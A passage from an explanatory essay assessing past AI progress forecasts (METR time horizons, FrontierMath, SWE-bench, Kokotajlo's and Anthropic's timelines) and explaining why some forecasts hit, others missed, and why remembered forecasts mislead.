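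The authors came to expect slower progress during 2025, but their forecasts then moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, every author on the new update expected AI researchers better than the best human ones in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. It is too early to judge that forecast.

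### What separated the hits from the misses

Forecasts that extended a measured trend usually got the direction right but underestimated the rate. METR's trend, in which time horizons doubled every seven months, implied that they would reach 12 hours in March 2027, but they did so thirteen months earlier. Past data can't show in advance that a new training method will change the growth rate, or when growth will level off. METR declines to fit a curve that flattens out because the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

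Recent data helped forecasters more than long experience did. The 2025 survey's forecast for FrontierMath was nearly exact, and it came just after a new result had raised the best score twelvefold. In the 2022 tournament, many superforecasters gave their first answers before they knew about Minerva, which put them at a disadvantage against experts who may already have seen the result. In contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel projected METR's horizons in 2026 with a median that matched growth from an earlier period.

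Reasoning from a mechanism worked when the forecaster estimated the size of each cause's effect. In July 2022, Steinhardt listed ways MATH scores might improve over the next year, such as larger models and better prompts, and estimated how many percentage points each could add. He expected about 14 points in total and later counted a gain of 18. He had forgotten that new models would train on more data, but the other causes added roughly what he expected. LeCun and Razied described a real cause of failure but didn't estimate how quickly developers could reduce it.

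Expertise made less difference than one might expect. Experts beat superforecasters on mathematics, but both gave the Olympiad result less than a 10% chance. In the 2025 survey, people who expected AI to surpass all human workers by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Steinhardt had earlier thought, based on casual conversations, that experts were worse than ordinary forecasters, but experts did well when they wrote down probabilities with a little money at stake.

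Forecasts over shorter periods are not always more accurate. Hypermind's participants were off by 38 points on the MATH benchmark with less than a year to go, and the AI Futures Project's model failed within three months. That model forecast a quantity that outsiders could barely observe, whereas FrontierMath had a public score.

#### Scores near their ceiling

When a benchmark has a maximum score, a small gap between the forecast and actual scores can hide a large error in the failure rate. On SWE-bench Verified, the survey forecast a score of 88% and the result was 80.9%, so models failed on 19.1% of tasks rather than the predicted 12%. If a job consists of several such tasks in a row, and failures are independent, the forecast implies a 50% length of 5.4 tasks and the result only 3.3. Anyone using test scores to forecast output length should therefore compare the failure rates.

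Benchmarks also stop measuring progress once models have nearly mastered them. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* adds that nobody can forecast the scores of much later models, because benchmarks hard enough to challenge them don't exist yet. Time horizons were meant to solve this by putting different tests on one scale, but METR's suite reached its limit at a time horizon of 16 hours.

That limit makes some forecasts impossible to score. For example, the LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* (2026) predicted that in 2026 or 2027 growth would fall back from about tenfold a year, but we can't tell from a horizon of "at least 16 hours" whether this is happening. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in the title of METR's November update that the abilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure". METR also leaves out some models, so the longest published horizon can be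 shorter than the longest that exists.

Even a good measurement may not answer a forecaster's question. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their method had a huge weakness, because nobody knows which time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers. They also began to use estimates of uplift and revenue. A forecast of useful output length has the same gap, because METR measures hours and customers read tokens.

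### Why remembered forecasts mislead

People remember forecasts that were strikingly right or wrong. In 2021, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast of the future of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that he "got it all right", then lists exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, two years earlier than he forecast, and an AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy about three years early. The wave of AI propaganda he expected did not appear. The post uses this forecast to introduce his next one, which few writers would do with a forecast that had failed.

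LeCun's slide became well known because it made a bold claim, he was famous, and later progress made the claim easy to criticize. Other people may have made the same argument with a sensible output length and date, but people have little reason to quote a modest forecast that turns out roughly right. Similarly, METR's trend is more likely to be cited than a series that stopped growing soon after someone plotted it.

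Panels reduce this problem but don't remove it. The 2022 tournament had 172 questions, and the Olympiad result gets attention because it was so surprising. The organisers of the 2025 survey recruited mostly through social media and a newsletter, and three quarters of the participants saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI. Their accuracy on benchmarks is weak evidence of how other people would have done.

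Vague forecasts are also hard to count as failures. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define "powerful AI" before putting the chance at about 6%. Its author gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wanted earlier milestones that people could check.

The misses are also correlated. Better training for reasoning contributed to the Olympiad result and to the growth in METR's horizons, so a forecaster who failed to expect it would have been wrong about both. Several low forecasts from the same years may therefore reflect one surprise, and they are weaker evidence that today's forecasts are also too low than the same number of independent misses would be.
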